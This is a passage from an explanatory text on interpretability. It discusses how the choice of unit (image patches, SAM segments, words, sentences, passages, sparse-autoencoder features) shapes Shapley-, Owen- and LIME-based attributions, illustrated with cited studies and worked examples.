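LIME fixes the patches before it runs the model, so it can't correct poorly chosen ones. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores to decide which regions to split. It first builds a tree of nested regions by starting from single pixels and repeatedly merging neighbours, preferring small, compact regions of similar colour, until one region covers the image. Then, starting from the top of the tree, it repeatedly splits the region with the highest score until it reaches a fixed number of model runs.

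At each split, a region's score is its Owen value, the average of its effect with its sibling hidden and its effect with its sibling visible. A full calculation is impractical for a deep tree because the number of model runs grows fourfold with each level and passes a million at the tenth. SHAP's own image tool uses the same formula but halves rectangles, so it needs many more cuts to reach the outline of an object. Rashid and colleagues report that their regions followed objects better than the rectangles did, and that the 20 participants in a user study preferred them.

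The choice of tree still affects the result, just as grouping the job with the address changed the score for savings. For example, the dog might be divided into patches of 400, 300 and 300 pixels, any two of which are enough for the model to recognize it.

| Which patches the tree pairs | Score of the 400 | Score of one 300 | Score of the other 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary Shapley values) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
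| the two 300s | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the 400 and the first 300 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The patch left out of the pair gets no credit. In the second row, the two paired 300-pixel patches total 600 pixels, which is enough to determine the answer, so the 400-pixel patch never makes a difference. A method that splits only high-scoring regions would then never look inside that patch. The tree pairs patches by colour, which doesn't show how the model uses them.

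Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, object to calculating Owen values from grids or SLIC superpixels, whose coarse and fine regions don't fit together consistently. They argue for scoring groups because a single pixel may have no effect while its neighbours are visible, and they infer that ordinary Shapley values wrongly give each pixel about zero. This overstates the point, because if no pixel ever changed the output, whichever others were visible, the group couldn't change it either. If a model recognises a dog when at least 500 of its 1,000 pixels are visible, each pixel matters when exactly 499 others are visible, and its Shapley value is 1/1,000. That score is useless to a person, who can't do anything with a thousand equal ones.

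### Patches that look like objects

If people are to read the explanation, it seems sensible for each patch to be something they recognise. *LIMEcraft* (2021) let users outline a region by hand, such as a mark on a patient's skin, because automatic patches went wrong on noisy images and partly covered objects. More recent methods leave the outlining to large segmentation models. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) describes a method that detects the objects in a picture and gives each one a Shapley value.

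In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) gave LIME the segments drawn by SAM (Segment Anything), a general-purpose segmentation model. SAM's segments can overlap and leave gaps, so they arranged the segments in a tree, dropped those smaller than 500 pixels and assigned the gaps to the nearest segment. A user can start with a whole car, for example, and then ask for scores for its doors and windscreen. They compared SAM's segments with four older kinds of patch on 100 photographs, keeping the number of patches about equal and highlighting at most three per image.

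| Patches | Photographs where hiding the highlighted area changed the class | Photographs where the highlighted area alone preserved the class | Size of highlighted area | Average rating by users (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |

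SAM has a large lead when the test hides the highlighted area, but Watershed does slightly better when the test keeps only that area. Neither test penalises highlighting too much, since highlighting the whole photograph would pass both. SAM's areas were somewhat larger than the others, which may explain part of its lead, though hardly all of it. Knab and colleagues also found that SAM's advantage was smaller for models that take smaller images, and they warn that SAM may do worse where recognising the meaningful parts takes expert knowledge.

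The 87 users rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding. The researchers acknowledge that an object-shaped patch can please users without matching what the model relies on. If the model needs only half the dog, the most natural patch is still the whole dog, which has twice as many pixels as the model needs. Dropping segments under 500 pixels could also hide a small shortcut, such as an identification code, in the region around it.

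Object-shaped patches have a clearer advantage on specificity, meaning that one cause has one effect. In one of Knab and colleagues' pictures, a dog plays a guitar, and the classifier's top three guesses were acoustic guitar (0.31), golden retriever (0.24) and electric guitar (0.07). A patch that covers only the guitar should mainly affect the two guitar scores. A patch that covers both a paw and the neck of the guitar may change all three, and we couldn't tell which part caused which change. LIME explains each class separately, so we can check this by comparing a patch's scores across classes.

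No patch gives fine control, because each is either hidden or shown. Fine control would require varying something by degrees, such as the share of the dog that is visible, and measuring the probability of "dog" instead of the final answer. Even that wouldn't help with the cutoff at 500 pixels, since the answer has only two values.

### Words, sentences and passages

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For text, LIME hides words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online messages as about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The highlighted words included the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Using a small unit revealed a shortcut, as the boxes around the codes did. If the unit had been the paragraph, the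 header words would have shared their score with everything around them.

Small units of text have a drawback that pixels don't. Suppose a language model rates letters from loan applicants. It rates Ana's letter "low risk", and the letter includes the sentence "I am not behind on my rent."

| What we hide | What the model reads | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | "I am not behind on my rent." | low risk |
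| the word "not" | "I am behind on my rent." | high risk |
| the whole sentence | nothing about rent | low risk |

The word "not" was decisive, but the sentence as a whole made no difference. Both results are correct because they use different contrast values. The word-level result compares what Ana wrote with its opposite, and the sentence-level result compares it with writing nothing. So choosing the unit in a text can also change the question. A bank that wants to know whether Ana's sentence helped her needs the sentence-level result, while an engineer who wants to know whether the model responds to the word "not" needs the word-level one.

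Large units can obscure a cause for the same reason that the three dog patches did. Suppose a model uses five retrieved passages to answer when a bridge opened, and two of them give the year 1932. Hiding either one alone doesn't change the answer, but hiding both does. Joining neighbouring passages into longer ones doesn't help if the two aren't neighbours. The useful group is "the passages that give the year", which we can form only by reading them.

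We learn more by editing the passages than by hiding them. If we change 1932 to 1957 in both passages and the answer becomes 1957, the year in the passages gives fine control over the year in the answer. An instruction such as "answer only if the passages mention a date" is a permissive cause, since it determines whether there is an answer. Hiding pieces of text can't show this difference, because it only tests what happens when each piece is present or absent.

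Researchers who study these methods usually treat the unit as a setting that the user chooses. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, an output and a set of sources, and returns one score per source. The user supplies the sources, as with the set of players in the Shapley formula, and they may be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, depending on the task.

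Direct comparisons of units are still rare. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares sentences with words for three methods of tracing a model's statements back to earlier parts of a conversation. The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on ten conversations from each of two collections, with about 60 statements to trace in each. Sentences worked better for two of the methods. One of these averages the model's attention weights, which tend to spike on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and grouping tokens into sentences evens out the spikes. Words worked better for the third method, AttnTrace, and on one collection they raised the share of true sources it found by 0.28. The researchers still used sentences throughout, partly because scoring words with AttnTrace was too slow at scale.

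The test is small, but it shows that the best unit can depend on the method as well as on the model and the text, so the criteria may not settle the choice on their own. If sentences do better because they smooth out noise in the attention weights, the result doesn't show that the model's output depends on whole sentences.

Converting scores between units raises the same problem of sums and averages as grouped columns. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes scoring every pair of tokens, then averaging the scores over each pair of sentences. A few polite words that the model ignored would then lower the score of Ana's sentence without weakening its influence. Some methods avoid this by hiding whole sentences, but they then measure the effect of sentences rather than tokens.

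Some language models cite their sources as they write. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the model must support each claim with numbered chunks of a document, and a chunk may be one sentence or 16. A citation to a 16-sentence chunk can be correct even if 15 of the sentences are irrelevant, so it is disproportionate in the same way as the patch with 2,000 background pixels. The citation also doesn't come from an intervention, so to find out whether the answer depended on the cited chunk, we would have to change the chunk and run the model again.

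### Units inside the network

Some researchers look for the right units inside the network instead of in its input. Their most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity at one place in the network as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. People call these patterns features, though they aren't inputs, and many correspond to recognisable ideas. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this size is distinct from the number of features the network actually has, which nobody knows.

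A dictionary's size affects how fine-grained its features are. In a well-known example, a small dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger one has separate features for base64 digits, letters and encoded text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues studied this systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the smaller ones then reproduced the network's activity better. Some features improved the result, so they captured something the smaller dictionaries had missed. Others only repeated what was already there in finer detail.

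Features also combine as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. The training method rewards using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combined features. When the researchers broke down the features of a large dictionary into simpler ones, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

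Woodward's argument for separate variables favours the six features, because they let someone change the colour without changing the shape. With the nine features, changing blue to red means switching one feature off and another on, and nothing in the dictionary marks what those two features have in common.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that splitting doesn't show that networks fail to organise ideas into broad and narrow ones, because this kind of method splits such hierarchies whatever the network does. The grain of the features therefore depends partly on the method.

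Leask and colleagues doubt that enlarging the dictionary will produce one correct set of units, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Proportionality makes that advice more definite. If a network labels both digits and letters as base64, the single feature is enough to explain that label. If digits and letters lead to different predictions of the next character, we need the split features to explain those predictions.
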